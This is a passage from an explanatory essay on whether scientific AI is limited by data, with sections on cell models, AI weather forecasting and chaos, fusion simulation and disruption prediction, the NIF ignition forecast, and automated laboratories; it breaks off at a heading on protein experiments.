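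Turbine, a company that builds models of cells, concludes that a model with relevant data can come close to the reproducibility of laboratory experiments for certain effects. That would meet part of the test proposed earlier for the data argument, in which predictions must match experiments as closely as repeated experiments match each other. But the entrants had data on other interventions in the same cells, so the contest did not show whether a model could predict these effects without such data.

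The 2026 contest removes that help. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that entrants must predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines, after seeing only unperturbed cells from each. Three lines are for practice and three decide the winners, whom Arc planned to announce in the second half of November. A good result would be the best evidence so far that models can apply what they learn from one type of cell to another. But it would be harder to tell why a team had won, because teams may use any training data, including their own. Arc could separate the effects of method and data by asking the leading teams to retrain their models on one shared dataset.

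### Testing models on harder problems

Andrea Califano, a computational biologist at Columbia University who also heads Biohub's New York centre, thinks many developers test their models on problems that are too easy. In Columbia University's *It's Time to Teach AI Some Biology*, he complains that they show how well a model can tell CD4 from CD8 T cells, two kinds of immune cell that antibodies already distinguish well. He has proposed 15 harder problems, modelled on David Hilbert's 1900 list of mathematical problems.

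The criticism also affects how to read the scaling studies. A model may need only a few thousand cells to learn an easy distinction, and its score will then level off even if more data might help with a harder task. The plateau that DenAdel's team found in tasks such as identifying cell types is therefore weak evidence about whether more data would help predict a patient's response to a drug.

Califano says that with current models "there will never be enough data", because the possible combinations of genes, RNAs, proteins and other molecules far outnumber the atoms in the universe. As with the 1.33 trillion triples of genes, however, data on every combination may not be needed, since most may follow simple rules. Califano's own remedy depends on such rules. He wants developers to build existing biological knowledge into their models to reduce the number of possibilities.

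He also blames the design these models take from language models, which he says works best when related items are close together, like words in a sentence. Genes that affect each other may be far apart in the genome. But some cell models already avoid this problem, including Kendiukhov's, which treats a cell's genes as an unordered set.

Adding existing biological knowledge to the models has not yet clearly worked either. GEARS, one of the programs that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested, uses a catalogue of known gene functions to predict the effects of genes missing from its training data. Its predictions were not consistently better than the average of the other experiments.

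## Weather: known equations and chaotic behaviour

Meteorologists have had equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture for more than a century, and have solved them on computers since the 1950s. Cell biologists have few such equations to use when data is scarce. Weather is still hard to forecast because it is chaotic. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on most standard measures, even though people often cite chaos as a reason why more capable AI would still run short of data.

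### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In a chaotic system, the rules leave nothing to chance, but small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until the outcomes are no more alike than two picked at random. Suppose that a forecaster's map of today's atmosphere contains a small error, and that errors grow at a rate k:

error after t days = initial error × exp(kt)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one she can tolerate. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the forecast horizon:

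T = (1/k) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

If errors double every two days, k is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Halving the initial error then adds two days to the forecast horizon. Adding ten days takes five halvings, so the initial error must be 1/32 as large. A forecaster who reduced the error by averaging independent readings would need 32², or 1,024, times as many readings.

| Initial error, as a share of the tolerated error | Forecast horizon | Readings needed, relative to the first row |
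|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 6 days | 1 |
| 1/16 | 8 days | 4 |
| 1/32 | 10 days | 16 |
| 1/256 | 16 days | 1,024 |

Errors the size of those in current forecasts double in about one day, so extending a forecast by ten days would require an initial error about 1,000 times smaller.

According to the formula, forecasters could still reach any horizon if they measured precisely enough. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who had described chaos in 1963, argued in 1969 that this might be impossible. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and errors grow faster in the small ones. An error in a single cloud soon spoils the forecast for the surrounding storm, and later the forecast for a whole weather system. Suppose that an error takes seven days to spread from medium-sized systems to the largest ones, and that each smaller step takes half as long as the next:

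7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ... = 14 days

Measuring ever smaller motions would extend the forecast range by ever smaller amounts, and the total would never exceed 14 days. Lorenz wrote that such systems are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems", according to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this finite limit.

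Lorenz's argument has weak points. *On the predictability of flows with many scales* (Snyder, 2004) noted that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow, while theories of turbulence suggest that a limit to predictability exists in three dimensions but not in two. Durran and Gingrich (2014) concluded that errors in the large-scale weather may often limit forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales.

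Physics-based simulations do support a limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig reduced the initial differences between forecasts step by step in ICON, a German physics-based model. The forecast horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, but only after the differences fell below about a tenth of today's uncertainty. Current forecasts have not reached that point, so better measurements would still help. With errors doubling daily, reducing the initial error tenfold would extend the horizon by a little over three days.

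### Forty years of reconstructed weather

Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps in measurements of the atmosphere. Meteorologists fill these gaps with a reanalysis, in which they run a physics-based model forward a few hours, correct the result towards the observations made in that time, and repeat the process through decades of records. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

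Huawei trained its Pangu-Weather model on 39 years of ERA5. Each map in the dataset gives 69 quantities, such as wind and temperature at various heights, at about a million points, or some 72 million numbers in all. At one map per hour, 39 years would give about 342,000 maps. The model learns to predict a later map from an earlier one, and it forecasts further ahead by using its own output as input.

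The training data for AI weather models contain a great deal of physics, because equations supplied the values that nobody measured. The models also usually start each forecast from an estimate of current weather produced by a physics-based system. Their success shows how much a program can learn from data and theory together, which is less encouraging for cell biology, where no comparable equations are known.

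Even so, the models needed far less data than some scientists had expected. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, cite an older estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster would find a past day that closely resembled today and predict that the same weather would follow.

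A simplified calculation shows why this takes so long. Suppose the weather in one region closely resembles today's on one day in 100. If the world had 16 independent regions, all of them would match at once on only one day in 10³², or about once in 3 × 10²⁹ years. But each region on its own would have about 146 matches in 40 years. Forty years of data could therefore be enough for a program that learned how weather develops locally and how neighbouring regions affect each other.

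Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that neural networks benefit from something similar, because they learn general rules and can apply what happened in one region to another. This supports the view that intelligence is the limit, since a better method removed the need for an amount of data that seemed impossible to obtain. Although chaos greatly increases the precision needed to describe today's weather, the rules of weather could still be learned from a few decades of records.

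*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models beat leading physics-based models on common measures for forecasts up to ten days ahead, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster once trained. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the AI model WeatherNext Cyclones predicted the track, strength and size of tropical cyclones in 2023 to 2025 as accurately as leading operational models did at least a day later. Its developers compare this gain to a decade of earlier progress. The model used much coarser inputs than regional physics-based models do, so the existing data contained more information about a storm's strength than meteorologists had realised.

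*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated forecasts for 178 cyclones and found that the operational AI models it tested outperformed ECMWF's physics-based forecasts by a larger relative margin near cyclones than worldwide. But physics-based models still do better on record-breaking weather, as Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

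### Starting conditions chosen with hindsight

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested how much further forecasts could reach with a better map of the starting weather. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to make a forecast from an ERA5 map, and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting map had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeated the process hundreds of times. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year not in GraphCast's training data.

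The adjustments reduced the squared error of ten-day forecasts by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. This shrank a typical error to about 37 per cent of its former size (√0.14). For 61 of the starting times, the researchers fitted the map to 32 days of later weather. Those forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary forecasts are at five, and they stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard. Yet the adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in such maps.

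The main objection is that Vonich and Hakim did this in hindsight, fitting each starting map to weather that a real forecaster would not have seen yet. In the main experiment they fitted the maps to only the first 14 days, and the forecasts remained better than ordinary ones until about day 30. But someone who knew the weather up to day 14 could start an ordinary forecast then and get much of the way to day 30.

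The adjustments also did not carry over well to other forecasts. When the researchers added the average adjustment to every starting map, the error fell by only 1 to 2 per cent. When they gave the adjusted maps to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Some of the changes therefore compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the map.

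*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, a follow-up by Vonich and Hakim from November 2026, confirmed how hard it is to separate errors in the starting maps from errors in the model. They left the maps alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal numbers, which improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the maps had. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the map only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well as GraphCast's. This reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 to 10 per cent. Changes that help two different models are more likely to be real corrections, so this method might improve records of past weather without new measurements.

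Vonich and Hakim think their results suggest that large-scale weather may be predictable more than 30 days ahead. They argue that if small errors imposed a two-week limit, no starting map should give a useful forecast beyond it. But their conclusion does not follow if errors grow more slowly in GraphCast than in the atmosphere. Someone who knows the outcome may then be able to find a starting map that leads the model to it, even if no measurement could have identified that map beforehand.

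### Error growth in AI models

Two years earlier, Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, had found this kind of slow error growth in Pangu-Weather. They ran sets of five three-day forecasts from slightly different starting maps with both Pangu-Weather and ICON. In one experiment, the maps differed by as much as the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and the forecasts diverged at similar rates in the two models.

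In the other experiment, the differences were 1,000 times smaller. The ICON forecasts moved apart very quickly at first, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but the Pangu-Weather forecasts separated about as slowly as before. After three days, Pangu-Weather underestimated the variance between forecasts by a factor of about 100,000. A researcher who relied on Pangu-Weather would wrongly conclude that precise enough measurements would allow forecasts arbitrarily far ahead.

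ICON is also only a model, and nobody can run the real atmosphere twice to check it. But its most detailed version explicitly calculates the physics of storm clouds. That version took 1.3 million processor-hours for this experiment, compared with 16 for Pangu-Weather.

Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Errors grew quickly at first in some of them, but rounding errors in the computer caused this growth. In two models, it disappeared when the researchers used a different type of processor. Chen and colleagues found that four AI models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also failed to reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale errors.

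Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained on all the variables at very short intervals reproduced something like the butterfly effect. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a model with the same design trained only on the slow variables, at longer intervals.

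Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that forecasts a day at a time was useful for 9.3 days, while the one that forecasts an hour at a time behaved more like ICON but was useful for only 2.0 days. (The hourly version also needs 24 times as many steps, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up.)

More complete data can therefore make an AI model's forecasts worse. A model given only large-scale weather data can learn the average effect of small motions without learning how quickly they magnify errors. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that this harms everyday forecasts, because the errors in today's starting maps are too large for the butterfly effect to matter much. They suspect it may harm forecasts in some rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone moves into cooler latitudes.

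### Removing the strongest storms

A lack of examples can be a more immediate problem than chaos. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained five versions of FourCastNet, a model developed at Nvidia, on weather from 1979 to 2015. They used all the data for one version. For another, they removed every map that contained a cyclone of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres an hour). For others, they removed only the maps with such storms in the North Atlantic or in the western Pacific.

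The team then tested the versions on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, with winds of at least 252 kilometres an hour. All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather. But the version trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast the Category 5 storms, even though its training data included many weaker ones. A forecaster who looked only at its global score would have missed this failure, because such storms are rare and cover little of the Earth.

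The versions whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean did better, and showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that ocean. They had apparently learned from strong storms elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model design, and a newer one might extrapolate better. But their result fits the poor performance of AI models on record-breaking weather. It also doesn't conflict with AI's recent success with cyclones, since WeatherNext Cyclones learned partly from a global database of past cyclones. Physics-based models have an advantage when extrapolating because their equations still apply to storms stronger than any on record.

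### Prediction, averages and control

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the exact course of a system, but this does not stop people from predicting its average behaviour or controlling it. A simple formula shows the difference:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, x goes to 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02, and keeps jumping around between 0 and 1. A small error doubles at each step on average, so predicting x to within 0.01 after 20 steps requires knowing its starting value to within about 0.00000001 (0.01/2²⁰). But the average over a long run is 0.5 for almost any starting value, so it can be predicted without a precise measurement.

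Controlling x is also much easier than predicting it. If x is exactly 0.75, the formula gives 0.75 again, but any small deviation roughly doubles at the next step. Suppose somebody measures x at every step and nudges it back towards 0.75. If her measurements are accurate to within 0.005, the deviation will grow only to about 0.01 before her next correction. Because she only has to predict x one step ahead, she can keep it near 0.75 indefinitely with measurements half a million times less precise than the 20-step prediction requires.

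Controlling a real system also requires a way to change it and knowledge of what each change will do. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a simulated Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm instead turned west, much as Hurricane Sandy did when it struck the US East Coast in 2012. Small changes to a chaotic system can therefore have large effects. But nobody can make such changes to the real atmosphere, and choosing even one days in advance requires an accurate forecast of its effect. Engineers have more control over a fusion plasma, whose turbulence is also chaotic, because they can adjust its magnetic field as the plasma moves.

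Predicting averages can require new data too, especially when conditions change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models can reproduce the climate statistics of the simulations they learned from. However, simplified models with missing variables have failed to predict how a system responds to an outside influence. A model might therefore predict average rainfall correctly for the present climate but not for a warmer one. Missing variables or unfamiliar conditions would cause this error, and they can also affect predictions of systems that are not chaotic.

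The same distinction applies in medicine. Doctors may never be able to predict which mutation will appear in a tumour next year. But a trial can still show that a drug halves the death rate, and doctors can change a patient's treatment as the tumour evolves.

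## Fusion: few experiments and costly simulations

A fusion reactor joins light atomic nuclei and collects the energy they release. The easiest reaction turns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into a helium nucleus and a neutron. Because nuclei repel each other, the fuel has to be hotter than about 100 million degrees before enough of them fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. Physicists know the equations that govern plasma, as they do for weather. Meteorologists also have records of the same atmosphere they want to forecast, but no fusion machine has yet run under the conditions of a power plant.

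Most large fusion experiments use a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the walls. To stay hot without outside heating, the plasma needs roughly

n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10²¹

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre and T is the temperature in thousands of electronvolts. One thousand electronvolts equals about 11.6 million degrees. The confinement time, τ, is the number of seconds the plasma would take to lose its heat at the current rate. With 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 170 million degrees (T = 15), the plasma would need a confinement time of two seconds.

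Researchers measure progress by the gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the power used to heat the plasma. A power plant needs a Q well above 1 because its equipment uses electricity and turning heat into electricity loses energy.

### Five problems with different limits

| Problem | Main limit now | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping heat in a turbulent plasma | Computation, then data | Faster simulations, and measurements of plasmas that heat themselves |
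| Avoiding disruptions (sudden losses of confinement) | Data | Records of disruptions on the machine in question |
| Walls that withstand neutrons | Data | A neutron source powerful enough to test materials |
| Breeding tritium | Engineering, then data | A complete breeding system around a working plasma |
| Cost | Engineering and money | Cheaper and more reliable parts |

Neutrons carry about four-fifths of the energy from fusion. Because they have no electric charge, magnets cannot stop them from hitting the walls. The neutrons knock atoms out of place and produce helium inside the metal, which can make it brittle. Engineers test materials in ordinary nuclear reactors, but most neutrons there have much less energy and produce less helium in steel. No existing facility can reproduce years of neutron damage in a fusion plant. IFMIF-DONES, a facility under construction in Spain, should come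 closer.

Tritium is scarce because half of any stock decays in about 12 years. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), an American company, expects its planned power plant, ARC, to produce about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power. At that rate it would burn about 62 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running, while the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. A plant would therefore have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons miss the lithium, so designers plan to add a material such as lead or beryllium, which can release two neutrons when one hits it. Physicists know these reactions well, but nobody has run a complete system for making tritium on a fusion reactor.

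Ordinary manufacturing faults, which more plasma data would not prevent, can also delay fusion by years. During tests in 2021, leaks appeared in a heat shield for ITER, a tokamak that 35 countries are building in southern France. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that the cause was cracks up to 2.2 millimetres long, partly due to chlorine left over from silver plating. The project decided to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe and removed a module that it had already installed. The newspaper puts the extra cost of the project's delay at about €5 billion.

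### Why simulations cost so much

The laws of electricity, magnetism and mechanics determine how a plasma moves. Tracking every particle is impossible, so physicists calculate how many particles are at each position and velocity. Position and velocity have three dimensions each, so the calculation has six.

At 170 million degrees, in a magnetic field of a typical strength for a large tokamak, electrons move in circles about a twentieth of a millimetre in radius and complete one in about seven trillionths of a second. Suppose a physicist wants to simulate a cube of plasma two metres wide at this level of detail, with 100 possible speeds in each direction:

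positions: 40,000³ = 6.4 × 10¹³

positions and velocities: 6.4 × 10¹³ × 100³ = 6.4 × 10¹⁹

updates per second of plasma: 6.4 × 10¹⁹ × 1.4 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10³⁰

A computer that performed 10¹⁸ updates a second would need almost 300,000 years to simulate one second.

Physicists reduce the computation by averaging over the circular motion, which removes one dimension and the shortest time step. They can then simulate a short period of turbulence in part of a plasma, but each simulation still takes too long to repeat for every change to a reactor's settings. A surrogate, which is a neural network trained on many runs of a slow simulator, can predict the simulator's results in a fraction of a second. But it may add its own errors to the simulator's, especially for conditions outside its training runs.

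DeepMind built TORAX, a simulator that can use surrogates. It solves linked equations for the heat of the nuclei, the heat of the electrons, the number of particles and the electric current in the plasma's core (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *TORAX*, 2024). Turbulence affects how quickly heat and particles escape, and a surrogate can supply those rates. TORAX can also calculate how the result would change with each input, so an engineer with 20 settings to adjust doesn't need 20 extra runs, varying one setting at a time, for every step towards a better design.

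Citrin and colleagues checked TORAX against an older simulator, RAPTOR, and the two agreed. That makes programming errors less likely, but two simulators that share an assumption can both be wrong about a real plasma. *TokaGrad* (2026), which describes a newer simulator, warns that small inconsistencies in one part of a simulator can spread and substantially change the final state of the plasma. Its comparison with TORAX covered only L-mode, a state in which the plasma loses heat relatively quickly. TORAX did not yet model the change to H-mode in the same way. In H-mode, a steep layer at the plasma's edge keeps in much more heat. ITER and SPARC, the tokamak that CFS is building in Massachusetts, both depend on H-mode for their highest gains.

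### A controller that learned in simulation

DeepMind began with the simpler problem of controlling a plasma's shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to operate the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator and then controlled the real machine, adjusting the coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

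The network did not need thousands of real experiments because the equations that link the coils to the plasma's shape are accurate and take fairly little computing to solve. It also received new measurements every ten-thousandth of a second and could use them to correct its errors, so it never had to predict a chaotic system far ahead. The experiment is good evidence that simulation can replace data under these conditions. It provides much less evidence about how fast heat leaks out through turbulence, which is harder to simulate.

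DeepMind and CFS announced a partnership in October 2025. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), CFS planned to use TORAX to help optimise SPARC before fully turning it on, and the companies would also test DeepMind's software for operating the machine. OODA Loop's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Partners with Google DeepMind* reports that Google expected to run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC started. These could save a lot of time on the real machine by ruling out poor settings, if the turbulence models are right for SPARC.

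### Learning from disruptions without having many

In a disruption, the plasma loses its heat and then its electric current, often within thousandths of a second. The heat can melt parts of the wall, and the changing current puts large forces on the machine. Researchers often accept disruptions on today's tokamaks to explore how far they can push a plasma. ITER has to keep disruptions below 1 per cent of discharges (single runs of the machine) at full power, according to *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026).

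A neural network can learn the warning signs of a disruption from records of past discharges, but a new machine has no such records. *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning* (Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang, 2019) found that a network trained on data from DIII-D, a tokamak in California, could predict disruptions on JET, a larger one in Britain. Adding a small amount of JET data to the training set improved its predictions.

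A new machine may need to supply many harmless discharges but few disruptive ones. In 2021 Zhu, Rea and colleagues tested a network on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, after training it on more than a thousand discharges from two American machines, along with thousands of harmless discharges and only 20 disruptive ones from EAST. The network had a 0.959 chance of rating a random disruptive discharge as more dangerous than a random harmless one, compared with 0.973 for a network trained on EAST's full training data. EAST's harmless discharges mattered because normal operation differs more between machines than the approach to a disruption does.

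If 1 per cent of ITER's full-power discharges ended in a disruption, it would need 2,000 discharges to collect even twenty disruptions. Showing that the rate was below 1 per cent would take about 300 discharges in a row without a disruption, by the same rule that applies to rare side effects in drug trials. ITER's operators will have fewer examples for improving their predictions as they get better at avoiding disruptions.

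Liu and colleagues tried to predict disruptions without training on any experiments from the new machine. They trained a network on data from EAST and tested it on 1,596 discharges from J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak. Its rate of accurate early warnings was only 50 per cent. The team then simulated disruptions in J-TEXT and calculated what its instruments would have recorded. Each simulation took a lot of computing, so they got 12 training examples from each by taking readings at 12 angles around the ring. They also adjusted the simulated signals to look more like real ones from EAST. The rate rose to 57 per cent.

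A gain of seven percentage points is modest, and far from what ITER requires. Suppose one discharge in ten would disrupt if nobody intervened, and operators could prevent every disruption they were warned about. Predicting 57 per cent of disruptions would still leave 4.3 per cent of discharges disrupting, and reducing that to 1 per cent would require predicting 90 per cent. Disruptions may also be harder to predict in ITER than in J-TEXT, because ITER's plasma will largely heat itself, which could cause disruptions unlike any in the existing records.

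Some researchers have tried other ways to deal with the shortage. Liu and colleagues describe a method that detects anomalies, so it can work from a machine's first discharge and retrain as more data arrive. Another method uses low-performance discharges to help predict disruptions in high-performance ones. Disruptions do less damage at low power because the magnetic energy of the plasma current grows with the square of the current, so a plasma at a third of full current has only a ninth as much magnetic energy to release. ITER could therefore collect examples fairly safely before it reached full power, though they might not include the kinds of disruption that self-heating causes.

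### Forecasting ignition from a few shots

The strongest example of simulation making up for scarce data comes from a different kind of fusion, driven by lasers. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a small capsule of deuterium and tritium until they fuse. By NIF's definition, the capsule ignites if it releases more fusion energy than the lasers delivered.

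In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of about 0.7. Repeats of the same design performed differently because small flaws in the capsules and variations in the laser had large effects. NIF could fire only about ten full-scale shots a year, according to Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, so researchers could not measure this variation by firing hundreds of identical capsules. They estimated it from the August shot and three repeats:

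1. They ran about 30,000 simulations with different combinations of eight inputs, which described such things as lopsided compression and capsule material mixing into the fuel. A neural network learned to predict the results.
2. For each of the four shots, they searched for the inputs that best explained the measurements, such as the number of neutrons and the temperature. This took about a million calculations, far too many to run as full simulations.
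3. They combined the results into an estimate of how much each input varied from shot to shot.
4. For the new design, they ran a few dozen more simulations, adjusted the network to match, and calculated the range of energies the same variations would produce.

The real shots were essential because a network trained only on simulations is limited to what the simulator captures. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, 2024), which runs NIF, quotes the physicist Brian Spears as saying this is "still not good enough" to predict an experiment, so his team corrects such networks with experimental results.

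The new design used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy and a slightly thicker capsule. A few days before the shot, the team told the laboratory's leaders that it had a 50.2 per cent chance of ignition, compared with 17.3 per cent for the 2021 design, and would probably release two to three times as much energy as the record shot, according to LLNL. On 5 December 2022 it released 3.15 megajoules, 2.3 times the record and about 1.5 times the laser energy. (The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so NIF was nowhere near producing power.)

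Later accounts make the forecast look more confident than it was. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model gave a probability of more than 70 per cent before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success—and It’s Actually Working* puts the published figure at 74 per cent, but also reports that later changes to the model's physics raised it from 50 to 70. According to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, said at the December 2022 announcement that the chance had been "better than 50%". The best estimate of the team's advance prediction is therefore about 50 per cent.

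A single success cannot distinguish a 50 per cent forecast from a coin toss, but it is evidence against the view that the new design was no better than the old one. By LLNL's figures, ignition was about three times as probable under the new forecast as under the old (50.2 against 17.3 per cent). By Kustowski and colleagues' figures, it was about seven times as probable (48 against 7 per cent). The forecast of the shot's energy yield is more impressive, because it could have been too high or too low. Kustowski's team reports that later shots with the same laser energy also matched the predictions.

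The new design was also close to the old one, with only 8 per cent more laser energy. The equations were known, and the four shots came from the same facility. Liu's team had simulations of J-TEXT but no real J-TEXT discharges to correct them, which may partly explain why they gained so much less. A few measurements from the machine being modelled seem to make a large set of simulations far more useful.

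### Plasmas that heat themselves

Most measurements of strong self-heating have also come from NIF's plasmas. A burning plasma gets most of its heat from its own fusion reactions, and Kustowski and colleagues date NIF's first to late 2020. But NIF's plasmas burn for less than a billionth of a second and have no magnetic field to hold them, so researchers can learn little from them about turbulence or disruptions in a tokamak.

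In a tokamak the neutrons escape, and the helium nuclei heat the plasma with about a fifth of the fusion energy. If the outside heating is P, the fusion power is QP and the helium supplies QP/5. The share of heating that comes from fusion is therefore

(QP/5) / (P + QP/5) = Q / (Q + 5)

| Gain, Q | Share of heating from fusion |
|---|---|
| 0.67 (JET's record, 1997) | 12% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 50% |
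| 10 (ITER's goal) | 67% |

No tokamak has reached even Q = 1. Researchers have measured the effects of weak self-heating, but they have to rely on theory and simulation for plasmas that mostly heat themselves. CFS says its simulations support the design of ARC, but lists areas of physics where data from SPARC should reduce uncertainty.

SPARC should provide the first of these measurements. In October 2025 CFS expected to turn it on fully in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios. By May 2026 the plan was to start operations in 2027, according to an Interesting Engineering report quoted in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026). POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that in late July CFS's chief executive said SPARC was about 80 per cent complete and gave no new date. CFS first aims to exceed Q = 1, at which point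 fusion would supply about a sixth of the heating. Its 2020 design papers predicted a Q of about 11, which would raise the share to 69 per cent.

ITER will take longer, although assembly has sped up. Workers installed the sixth of its nine main modules almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the seventh in late November. The last two are due by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). But Sözcü puts the first plasma experiments in 2034, and under ITER's 2024 schedule the reactor will not use deuterium and tritium until 2039. If SPARC works as planned, researchers could have measurements of a self-heating tokamak plasma about ten years earlier and use them to correct their simulations of ITER before it burns any tritium.

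## Whether AI can produce the missing data

SPARC should give physicists measurements that they could not have got by reasoning, but people first have to design and build it. If AI systems could invent instruments and run experiments as well as analyse the results, a shortage of measurements might not last long. This is the most important reply to the data argument, because people who make it agree that the data are missing and disagree only about how long the shortage will last. *Who's working on it?*, an online essay about AI-controlled experiments, points out that current models rely on data that human scientists collected. An AI system that chose its own experiments could test for causes directly.

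In an automated laboratory, software proposes a batch of experiments, a program checks that the robots can perform them, the robots carry them out, and instruments record what happens. The software then uses the results to propose the next batch. The amount of human help varies.

### Choosing the most informative experiment

Software that always tries the recipe with the best predicted result may settle for the first one that works fairly well. It can instead choose the experiment from which it expects to learn most. If a test has a probability p of succeeding and its result is always right, the expected information in bits is

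H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is largest, at 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. It is zero when the software already knows what will happen.

Suppose a chemist wants to know how much salt a reaction can tolerate. The limit is equally likely to be in any of 16 ranges, separated by 15 levels she can test. At the lowest level, the reaction has a 1 in 16 chance of failing, so the test gives 0.34 bits of information on average. A test at the middle level gives 1 bit. Finding the right range takes 4 bits (log₂ 16), so four tests are enough if she halves the possibilities each time. Working up from the lowest level would take 8.4 tests on average and 15 at worst. If one result in ten were wrong, each test would give at most 0.53 bits, and she would need at least seven or eight tests.

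To halve the possibilities each time, she has to wait for one result before choosing the next test. If she can run several at once, she can save time by doing more tests.

| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 |

Running the tests one at a time is best if each is expensive but quick. If each takes a year, it is better to run all 15 together.

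Some laboratories combine the two aims. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes CAMEO, a system that maps how a material's structure varies while searching for better properties. CAMEO may choose an experiment for the information the experiment could provide, even if another seems more likely to give a good result.

Researchers can also learn very little from a large batch of experiments. In October 2026 Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one used AI to look for a reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins the pieces on either side. The system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that nearly all of them contained two incompatible ingredients, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. Because the failures shared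 this fault, the team learned little more from hundreds of them than it would have from a few. One experiment without the problem ingredient worked. After the chemists and the AI replaced that ingredient, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and then six of seven in the final run. The project took about a month, so cutting the planning time from 30 minutes to 30 seconds would hardly have shortened it.

### Cheaper protein in six rounds

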